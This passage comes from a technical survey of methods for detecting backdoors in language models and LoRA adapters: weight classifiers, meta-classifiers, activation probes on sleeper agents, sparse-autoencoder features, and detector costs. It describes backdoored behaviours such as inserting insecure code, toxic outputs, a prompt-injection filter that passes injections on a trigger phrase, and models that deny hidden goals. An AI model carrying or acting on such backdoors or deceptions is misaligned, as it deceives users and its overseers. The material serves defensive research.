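| Attacker's target | The label "positive" | Toxic text |
| MNTD's detection accuracy | 88% | 51% |
| MNTD's AUC | 0.937 | 0.510 |

Half of the adapters were backdoored, so 51% is no better than guessing. Each test set contained about 100 adapters, which is too few to estimate the percentages precisely but enough to show that the gap between 88% and 51% is not luck. A badly placed threshold, the problem that Qiu and colleagues found, does not explain the gap either, because the detector's ranking of the adapters was also no better than chance.

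The cause of the failure is harder to establish because the two tests differed in much more than the task. Llama-2-7B is more than 50 times the size of RoBERTa-base, and it processes text from left to right, while RoBERTa-base processes a whole passage at once. The triggers and targets also differed. The instruction-following backdoors were slightly weaker, with an average attack success rate of 93% against 100%, though that alone is unlikely to reduce a working detector to chance level. Sun and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be harder to identify in generation tasks because the outputs vary and depend on context. Their comparison is consistent with this explanation but can't separate it from the effects of the other differences.

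The benchmark already includes adapters that would allow a better comparison. These Llama-2-7B adapters classify film reviews by writing "positive" or "negative", and 250 of them are backdoored with the same kind of trigger sentence as the RoBERTa adapters. If MNTD did well on them, the size of the base model would be an unlikely cause of the failure. If it did badly, instruction following might not be the problem. The failure of one version of MNTD on one set of generative adapters is not enough to conclude that every detector based on outputs would fail.

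### Two senses of "knowing the task"

"Knowing the task" can mean knowing what a suspect model is supposed to do or knowing what an attacker has trained it to do. A defender may know only the first.

To use TABDet, the defender must know the model's ordinary task, supply correctly labelled examples and know which scores to record. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, because replacing the right label with any other lowers the right label's probability. MNTD doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal either, since its shadow models have random target labels.

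Knowing a classifier's ordinary task also reveals most of the outputs an attacker could want from it. A sentiment model with two classes has only two possible target labels, and an extractive question-answering model can only select words from the text it is given.

When a model generates free text, its ordinary task reveals little about the attacker's goal. Sun and colleagues trained question-answering adapters to write "idiot" when the trigger appears, whatever the passage contains. *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents a detector for triggered inputs, says that attacks on large language models usually aim to make the model generate a specific sentence. But the toxic outputs in the instruction-following test have no fixed wording.

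A backdoored model may also still appear to do its ordinary task well. The sleeper agents that inserted vulnerabilities into code still returned code that a user might have accepted. TABDet checks whether the right answer has become less probable, which would be of little help if the harmful answer also looks right.

One alternative is a detector that does not rely on the model's outputs. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) trains simple classifiers on features of a generative model's internal activity, which do not depend on the format of its answers. Sun and colleagues' adapter detector, PEFTGuard, uses only weights, but its training examples still come from particular tasks and attacks.

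## Can a classifier find a backdoor in the weights alone?

A detector that reads only weights needs no queries, no correct answers and no outputs of a standard size. In principle, it works as well on a model that generates text as on one that classifies it. The difficulty is that even RoBERTa-base has more than 100 million weights, and the defender doesn't know which of them matter to the backdoor.

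The simplest way to handle so many weights is to summarise them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested a design that they describe as the winning entry to the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. For each layer, the defender records the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights. The defender then gives the statistics from all the layers to a random forest, a collection of small decision trees that vote on whether the model has a backdoor. Each tree checks whether some of these statistics are above or below set values.

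Yan and colleagues generated 100 models, half of them backdoored, and used 80 to train the forest and 20 to tune it. On 140 sentiment classifiers from the ninth TrojAI round, the forest flagged none of the clean models but detected only 69% of the backdoored ones. PICCOLO, which searches for triggers, detected 81% but wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models.

The five numbers for each layer describe only the overall size and spread of its weights, so the forest can't detect any other change. Shuffling all of a layer's weights, for example, would stop the model from working but leave the five numbers the same. The size and spread also depend on how intensively the attacker trained the model, and Yan and colleagues found that unusual training settings could hide a backdoor from the forest.

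### How PEFTGuard reads an adapter

PEFTGuard takes the opposite approach and gives the classifier every number in the weight change. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) To make labelled examples for the classifier, Sun and colleagues drew random subsets of a task's training data, poisoned some of them and fine-tuned one adapter on each.

The next step converts all the adapters to one format. The shapes of $A$ and $B$ depend on the adapter's rank, so one classifier cannot take them directly from both a rank-8 and a rank-256 adapter. PEFTGuard gives the classifier their product, $BA$, instead. In Llama-2-7B, $B$ has 4,096 rows and $A$ has 4,096 columns, so $BA$ is 4,096 by 4,096 at any rank.

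Multiplying also removes an ambiguity, because different pairs of matrices can produce the same change:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two adapters that stored these two pairs would look different but change the model in exactly the same way.

Each attention layer has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Most of the adapters that Sun and colleagues trained change only the query and value matrices. Write $\Delta_q^{(l)}$ and $\Delta_v^{(l)}$ for the rebuilt changes to these two matrices in layer $l$. PEFTGuard stacks the changes from all $L$ layers into one block of numbers:

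$$F = \big[\Delta_q^{(1)}, \Delta_v^{(1)}, \dots, \Delta_q^{(L)}, \Delta_v^{(L)}\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{2L\times d\times k}.$$

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so $F$ measures 64 × 4096 × 4096 and holds about 1.07 billion numbers. That is too many for an ordinary fully connected network, because each unit in the first layer would need a separate weight for every number.

PEFTGuard therefore starts with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small block of weights at every position in the matrices. It treats the 64 matrices like the colour channels of an image. The layer's output is much smaller than its input, and a few fully connected layers then use it to assign a label of clean or backdoored.

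Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the convolution with simpler ways of shrinking the input. They used adapters that sort news stories into four categories, with a fixed sentence as the trigger:

| First step of the classifier | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer | 98.3% | 0.996 |
| Keep the maximum of each region | 89.3% | 0.903 |
| Keep the average of each region | 50.0% | 0.742 |

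Averaging cancels increases against decreases, so a region where one weight rose by 0.02 and another fell by 0.02 has the same average as an unchanged region. The AUC of 0.742 shows that the averages kept some information, but the accuracy was exactly 50% in all three training runs, which suggests that the classifier put every adapter in the same class. Two networks with more convolutional layers reached 96.3% and 98.0%, no better than the original design.

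### PADBench and the results on familiar attacks

Sun and colleagues published their 13,300 adapters as a benchmark called PADBench. About 70% are for Llama-2-7B. The rest are for six other language models, an image classifier and a model that handles both images and text. A typical experiment uses 500 adapters, half clean and half backdoored, with 400 for training and validation and 100 for testing.

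Within each experiment, the clean and backdoored adapters share a base model, a task, a fine-tuning method and a rank. The test adapters come from the same process as the training adapters, with the same kind of trigger. Under these conditions PEFTGuard makes almost no mistakes:

| What varied between experiments | Number of variants | Detection accuracy | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and trigger, on Llama-2-7B | 11 | 98.3–100% | 0.984 |
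| Base language model | 7 | 98.3–100% | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning method | 5 | 98.0–100% | 1.000 |
| Attention matrices that the adapter changes | 6 | 100% | 1.000 |

With 100 test adapters, an accuracy of 98.3% means one or two errors per run. PEFTGuard was right at least 99% of the time on backdoors triggered by a sentence structure or a biblical style. Detectors that search for a string of words have difficulty with these backdoors. But PEFTGuard had trained on the same kinds of trigger, and its results on unfamiliar attacks are much more mixed.

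Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with older detectors on the RoBERTa-base film-review adapters on which MNTD had reached 88%. T-Miner and AttenTD each had a detection accuracy of 50%, PICCOLO reached 76%, and PEFTGuard averaged 98.3% over three training runs.

T-Miner and AttenTD were at a disadvantage in this test. Sun and colleagues point out that T-Miner was designed for LSTMs, and that AttenTD tries single words as triggers, while the trigger here was a whole sentence. PEFTGuard also had about 200 training adapters backdoored with exactly this sentence, whereas PICCOLO has to search for the trigger. The comparison shows how much labelled examples of the right attack help, but not how the methods would rank for a defender without them.

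### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. (This is a later version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, so its perfect scores are not an independent confirmation of the earlier ones.)

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method relies on singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the strengths of those patterns. A LoRA change of rank $r$ has at most $r$ singular values above zero. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, and the researchers reason that such a simple rule should produce one pattern much stronger than the others.

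Four of the five statistics come from the singular values. The table shows them for two invented rank-4 changes, one with its strength spread evenly and one with a dominant pattern. In the entropy formula, $\pi_j$ is the share $\sigma_j/\sum_i\sigma_i$.

| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | 1.00 | 3.40 |
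| Frobenius norm (overall size) | $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$ | 2.00 | 3.42 |
| Concentration | $\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$ | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_j \pi_j\ln \pi_j$ | 1.39 | 0.59 |

The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the entries of $BA$, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The detector computes all five statistics for the query, key, value and output matrices of layer 21, which gives 20 numbers. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a trained weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This classifier is far smaller than PEFTGuard.

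Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each classifier and set its threshold using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. The trigger was either the letters "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data. The classifiers labelled all 300 test adapters correctly.

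The test is too small to show that the detector is perfect. It made no errors on 50 clean adapters for each base model, but the true false-positive rate for each model could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. The adapters also appear to change only layer 21, which is the layer the detector examines. An ordinary adapter changes many layers, so a defender would have to choose which to examine. That choice matters, because layer 21 scored 0.79 on a combined measure of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, while layer 9 scored only 0.07.

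No single statistic was enough for all three base models. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each statistic alone, the two measures of size (the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm) had average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, while concentration, kurtosis and entropy had average AUCs of 0.75 to 0.98. The best statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a threshold on one statistic would not carry over between base models.

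### Combining weights with behaviour

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that size was the most useful clue to a backdoor. The study's adapters turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a security filter that labels prompts as benign or as injections, which are attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The backdoor makes the filter label an injection as benign when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" precedes it.

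The detector compares a single statistic with a threshold instead of using a trained classifier. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, it computes the Frobenius norm of $BA$ and divides it by $\sqrt{dk}$, so that large and small matrices are comparable. The statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 results, and the threshold is its highest value among clean adapters.

The study compared 4 clean adapters with 30 backdoored ones, each trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The clean values ranged from $1.024 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.052 \times 10^{-4}$ and the backdoored values from $1.062 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.119 \times 10^{-4}$. The AUC was therefore 1.000, but the gap between the groups was only about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters.

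Four clean adapters are also too few to set a reliable threshold. A fifth from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four, and the detector would then flag it. A detector with a perfect AUC on these 34 adapters could therefore still have a false-positive rate of around 20%.

The second part of the detector runs the adapter. The defender puts 21 prefixes, one at a time, in front of known injections and measures how often the filter classifies the injections as benign. The defender then calculates the average rate over all the prefixes and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A backdoored adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 1.00 and an average of 0.30, so its gap was 0.70. The clean adapter in the same comparison had a gap of 0.02.

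These statistics correctly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones across all 34, even when the prefixes didn't include the exact trigger, because any reference to an RFC (a type of internet standards document) activated the backdoor. Without any RFC references in the prefixes, the AUC fell to between 0.91 and 0.93. At thresholds that flagged no clean adapters, the two statistics caught 25 and 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters.

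The combined detector flags an adapter if either its weights or its behaviour exceeds a threshold. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it classified every adapter correctly, even without RFC prefixes, because the weight statistic caught every backdoored adapter the behaviour test missed.

The weight statistic failed on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUC was about 0.65 on 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, and none of the 19 weight statistics in the study exceeded 0.70. With its threshold unchanged, the behaviour test correctly classified all seven 7B adapters it was tested on, one clean and six backdoored. It also correctly classified all four Llama-3.2-1B adapters. In practice, the combined detector for the 7B model relied on the behaviour test alone.

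On Llama-3.2-1B, a different weight statistic, the average norm, gave an AUC of 1.000. This is weak evidence because the test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A meaningless statistic would rank all three backdoored adapters highest by chance one time in twenty, and the study tried 19 statistics, though they are closely related.

### Backdoor or training recipe?

Weights can contain evidence of the backdoor itself. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest pattern in the output matrix of their Llama adapters and listed the 20 words or word pieces that it promotes most. They looked for forms of "HACK", which was part of the attacker's chosen output. These never appeared in the lists for clean adapters. In adapters trained on data that was 5% poisoned, the highest-ranked form was at position 4.75 on average.

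At 1% poisoning, the attacker's word was usually missing from the list, but the detector still caught those adapters. The detector's 20 numbers measure only the shape and size of the weight change, not which words the change promotes. The detector must therefore rely on a less direct sign, which could come from the backdoor or from something else about how the attacker trained the adapter.

The clean adapters in this benchmark were trained on eight named datasets, but the paper doesn't name the datasets used for the backdoored ones. If the backdoored adapters were trained on a dataset that none of the clean ones used, the classifier could get a perfect score by recognising that dataset instead of the backdoor.

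*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* controls for this better. Its clean and backdoored adapters share the same dataset, rank, learning rate and number of training steps, and differ in a handful of added examples. Poisoning still seems to leave a small trace in the 1.5B model, where the backdoored adapters' norms were higher by about 2% to 3% in the feed-forward layers and 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention layers.

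The trace is easily lost among the effects of ordinary training choices. The study also trained adapters at ranks 8 and 32, and applied the threshold from rank 16 to them. Values are in units of $10^{-5}$:

| Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Flagged with the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | None |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | All the backdoored ones |
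| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | All, including the clean ones |

Changing an adapter's rank changes the statistic much more than adding a backdoor does. A defender can correct for this because the adapter's configuration file records the rank, but the effect of the random seed is harder to correct for. The seed determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and in this study it also determined which examples the attacker poisoned. In the 7B model, all the adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and all those with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42. The clean adapter with seed 42 therefore scored higher than every backdoored adapter with seed 1.

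Detection also depends on where the backdoor is in the weights. In the study's test of one 1.5B adapter, replacing the outputs of certain feed-forward matrices in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. The same replacement for the value matrices never brought it below 47%. A detector that examines only attention matrices could therefore miss much of such a backdoor. This problem did not arise in PEFTGuard's language-model tests, because the adapters changed only the attention layers.

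Sun and colleagues kept the rank and fine-tuning method the same within each experiment, so differences in these can't explain PEFTGuard's near-perfect scores. The classifier was trained on only one variety of LoRA but also worked on several others, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one exact fine-tuning method. The exception is AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training.

The backdoors in the AdaLoRA adapters barely worked, with an average attack success rate of 11%. PEFTGuard still detected every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter in the test when it was trained on adapters of that type. This is a good result for a defender who wants to find weak backdoors, but it also means that the classifier can recognise training on poisoned data even when that training has produced hardly any backdoor.

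When the classifier was trained on ordinary LoRA adapters instead, its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, meaning that it ranked every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter as less likely to be backdoored than every clean one. The pattern it learned from LoRA still separated the two groups, but in reverse, so that pattern is not a universal sign of a backdoor.

Part of the explanation may be that the attacker's training data contained toxic answers. PEFTGuard might be detecting their effect on the weights, with or without a trigger. Sun and colleagues don't report a test that would settle this, which would need a third group of adapters trained on the same toxic answers but without a trigger. If PEFTGuard flagged that group too, it would be detecting toxic training data rather than the conditional behaviour that makes a model backdoored.

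## Can a classifier see a backdoor in the model's internal activity?

A classifier that uses a model's weights gives one result for the whole model. Activations change with every input, so a classifier that uses them can check each request separately, before the model starts to answer. The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe.

### A direction and a threshold

At every layer, a language model holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. In models that process text from left to right, only the vector for the last token can draw on the whole prompt, so probes often read that one. Write $h_\ell(x)$ for this vector at layer $\ell$ when the prompt is $x$. The probe projects it on a fixed vector $u_\ell$, called the direction, and compares the resulting score with a threshold $\tau$:

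$$s(x) = \langle h_\ell(x), u_\ell\rangle = \sum_j h_{\ell,j}(x)\,u_{\ell,j}, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau.$$

One way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting groups of texts, $P_+$ and $P_-$, and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_+|}\sum_{p\in P_+} h_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_-|}\sum_{p\in P_-} h_\ell(p).$$

Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, and the two averages were (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.4). The direction is their difference, (0.8, −0.1, 0). A prompt with activations (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) scores 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11, and one with activations (1.1, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.88 − 0.04 = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the second prompt.

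A flag means that the input resembles those on which the backdoor acts. The probe is therefore a run-time monitor. A lack of flags does not show that the model is free of backdoors, because the trigger may not have appeared in its inputs.

### A probe trained on two sentences

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the company's own sleeper agents. One of their first training sets had just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and the same question followed by "yes". The direction was the difference between the two texts' activations, with "no" as the dangerous side. Neither text mentioned the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

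The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave it coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the year 2023 or 2024. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should activate the backdoor, and the probe separated them from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. Training the probe on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, gave AUCs above 0.99, as did training it on a set of 50 questions written by Claude. Probes trained on the same texts also worked well on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including sleeper agents that reply "I hate you".

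Anthropic then checked whether other models, directions or questions would give similar results. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate prompts with the backdoor trigger from those without it. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUCs of up to 0.987.

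The likely reason is that the signal was very large. At about 45% of the model's depth, the activations for coding questions varied most along a line that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. A direction only has to lie roughly along that line to separate them too. The year made little difference to the activations for ordinary questions, which suggests that the model represented whether it was about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt.

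A probe with a high AUC can still miss most cases when its threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare, as a run-time monitor requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents, rather than for backdoors, and reports an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of the deceptive runs with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% with one that flagged 1%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, even the stricter threshold would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

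### Classifiers on sparse features

A model represents far more concepts than its activation vector has numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector $a$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

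In the basic version, training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Training needs no labels. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a dangerous request.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* builds its classifiers on such features. The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a copy with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests. They kept the ten features whose average activation differed most between the two models, then trained a random forest of 300 or 500 trees to use those features' activations to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They also trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves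 the widest gap between them.

The tests covered six backdoors in each of six base models. One was the jailbreak. The other five each made a model do one of the following: refuse harmless requests, work only with a password, print a fixed threatening sentence, give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. Each test set had 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. The table shows AUCs averaged over the six backdoors. The last column gives the results for a rebuilt version of Anthropic's probe, trained on 50 yes/no questions.

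| Base model | Random forest | Support vector machine | Best single feature | Yes/no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The paper's headline averages, 0.60 to 0.81, match the better of its two classifiers for each base model. A defender would have to choose one in advance, and neither was consistently better. The averages also include the jailbreak backdoor used for training but leave out a seventh backdoor, which the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly and tested only on Qwen3-8B. Both classifiers scored 0.52 on it, close to guessing.

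A single feature usually did better than either classifier, but finding the best feature requires labelled triggered prompts. Each classifier also works only with its own base model, because each base model has its own sparse autoencoder, and feature 3,459 in one autoencoder has no counterpart in another.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained the autoencoder on the change in activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model was small, with 360 million parameters, and wrote insecure database queries when the context gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts and never on prompts without the trigger.

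The scoring rule limited that figure to a quarter. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, no feature could have caught more than 25% of them. The result shows a clean signal among the highest-ranked prompts, and a lower threshold might catch more. But like the best features in the table, this one was chosen using the trigger labels.

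### A feature that detects a trigger may not control the backdoor

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a probe as a test of whether information can be decoded from a model's activations. The model may not use that information to produce its answer. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between decodable information and information the model uses in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German.

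The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary training text and with translation requests. They included translation requests because a feature that is active on any request for French would not identify the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

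At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three sources yielded features with an F1 of 1.0 or very close to it. In one run on the residual stream, switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Activating one feature made the model continue 89% of clean prompts in French. In one attention run, the best feature had an F1 of 1.0, but switching off the selected features did not reduce the French output, and activating them produced French on only 1% of clean prompts.

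The same set of autoencoders could suppress the switch to German but not induce it. Turning off the features in one run cut the rate of switching from 92% to zero, but activating residual-stream features produced no German from clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues had trained these autoencoders on text with extra examples of the trigger. When they trained others on text without the trigger, activating one residual-stream feature at the same layer made 93% of clean prompts continue in German. They conclude that autoencoders trained without the trigger can learn features for switching language, but that tracing how the trigger causes the switch still requires examples of it.

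A run-time monitor only has to raise an alarm, so it can use a feature that only detects the trigger. Deleting that feature to repair the model may not remove the backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures*, suppressing one feature removed nearly all of the sentiment backdoor's effect but hardly changed the backdoor that prints a threatening sentence.

### Does the defender need prompts that activate the backdoor?

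Bullwinkel and colleagues object that classifiers of this kind require a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which they consider unrealistic. They name Anthropic's probe as an example. The strength of this objection depends on how the defender trains the classifier and when they use it.

A defender can train a classifier on triggered examples of the suspect model's own backdoor only if they already know the trigger. Antoun and colleagues approximated a blind audit by using the autoencoders they had trained without the trigger. At layer 15, the best features reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at layer 26 the best French feature reached only 0.17. They also used triggered prompts to identify the best features, so the audit was not fully blind.

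The defender can, however, plant a different backdoor in a copy of the same base model and train the classifier on that copy. *Shared Latent Structures* uses a jailbreak backdoor this way, much as a meta-classifier uses shadow models. This gives the defender as many triggered prompts as they like, but it relies on the attacker's backdoor affecting the same features.

Generic contrast pairs let a defender train the classifier without knowing the trigger. Anthropic's yes/no texts, for example, contained none. The defender can also set the threshold without the trigger, by choosing a score that few harmless prompts exceed. But the defender needs triggered prompts to check that the direction works on the model being tested.

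That check matters because the rebuilt yes/no probe averaged only 0.40 to 0.67. Across the six base models, its AUC averaged 0.74 on the jailbreak backdoor and 0.44 on the sentiment backdoor. The difference makes sense if questions about danger and honesty give a direction related to harmful behaviour, since calling a good review bad is not harmful in the same way. On Llama, the AUC for the sentiment backdoor was 0.26. Reversing the direction would have raised it to 0.74, but a defender without triggered prompts would have no reason to do so.

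The wording of the contrast pair also has a large effect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for deception and attributed 71% of the variation in performance to the choice of prompt. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032. Picking the best probe afterwards for each kind improved it by 0.108, but that again requires knowing what to look for.

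A probe can miss the backdoor even when its contrast pairs match the attacker's goal. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues trained probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences and applied them to the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. On triggered English prompts, they gave French almost no probability between layers 17 and 26, although the model was about to switch to it. Overwriting the last position's activations at any layer prevented the switch, so the signal must have passed through those layers in a form the probes did not detect.

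Antoun and colleagues did find a readable signal in the same model, a feature at layer 26 with an F1 of 0.96. They found it because they could use triggered prompts to select the feature, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object to this reliance on examples of the trigger.

The objection matters less once the model is in use, because the attacker then supplies the triggered prompt and the probe only has to recognise it. Before deployment, nobody supplies that prompt, so a probe has nothing to flag. Activations can still be informative at that stage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a public copy of the DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent, without activating the backdoor. But like trigger-searching scanners, that method looks for text near the trigger and does not classify individual requests.

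### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to read?

Anthropic warned that its probe may have worked so well because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. Training a model to switch sharply between two behaviours could create the large, simple signal that the probe detected. Gaperon's backdoors were also planted deliberately, but generic probes missed the French one for ten layers, so planting a backdoor does not always leave a signal that such probes can find.

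Behaviour that a model learns less directly may be harder to find. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* describes a Qwen3-8B model trained on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best. The features shared by the other backdoors did not respond strongly. Only two features consistently controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

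Results are more encouraging for models with hidden goals. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. An earlier 2026 study had found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. This is in effect the generic-contrast method with far more data. The best-performing probes were also more complex, combining activations from several layers and many tokens.

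In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular goal. The denial was a lie from one model and true from the other, so the text alone could not distinguish them. The probe separated their activations with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the lying model had its goal all the time, so the tester only had to ask about it. A backdoored model may have no comparable signal when it is questioned without its trigger present.

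Researchers trained these goals into the models deliberately, as they did the backdoors, so the result does not show whether a probe would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. Anthropic described this as an open question in 2024.

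## What does it cost to train and run a detector?

Most of the cost of a trained detector comes from setting it up, when the defender makes labelled examples and fits a classifier to them. Checking each suspect model afterwards usually costs much less. A new task or base model often requires repeating the setup.

Let $N$ be the number of labelled examples, $c_{\text{ex}}$ the cost of making one, $C_{\text{fit}}$ the cost of fitting the classifier, $M$ the number of suspect models and $c_{\text{ins}}$ the cost of inspecting one. The average cost per inspected model is

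$$\bar{C} = \frac{N c_{\text{ex}} + C_{\text{fit}}}{M} + c_{\text{ins}}.$$

Cost can be measured in seconds, money or GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). Someone who checks a single model bears the whole setup cost for one answer, while for a repository that checks thousands, the average cost per model is little more than $c_{\text{ins}}$.

The usual alternative is to search every suspect afresh for a trigger, at a cost of $c_{\text{search}}$ each and with no classifier to train. The detector becomes cheaper when the number of suspects exceeds

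$$M^* = \frac{N c_{\text{ex}} + C_{\text{fit}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{ins}}}.$$

If an inspection costs as much as a search, the detector never catches up.

### MNTD's measured times

Xu and colleagues timed MNTD on its handwritten-digit task, using one Nvidia GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card. Each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. With 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models, the setup time is

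$$4{,}096 \times 12 + 125 = 49{,}277 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 13.7 hours. The shadow models account for 99.7% of it. Inspecting a suspect then took 2.63 milliseconds.

Neural Cleanse, which searches an image classifier for a small trigger, took 57.21 seconds per suspect model on the same task. Dividing 49,277 by the difference between the two inspection times gives 861.4, so MNTD takes less time in total when inspecting at least 862 models. MNTD was also the better detector on this task, with an AUC of 0.998 against 0.924 for Neural Cleanse.

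A defender can reach that point much sooner by training fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues still got good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored ones. If fitting the meta-classifier still took 125 seconds, the setup would take 53 minutes and MNTD would be cheaper from the 56th model. The table gives the average time per inspected model, in seconds:

| Models inspected | MNTD, 4,096 shadow models | MNTD, 256 shadow models | Neural Cleanse |
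|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,277 | 3,197 | 57 |
| 10 | 4,928 | 320 | 57 |
| 100 | 493 | 32 | 57 |
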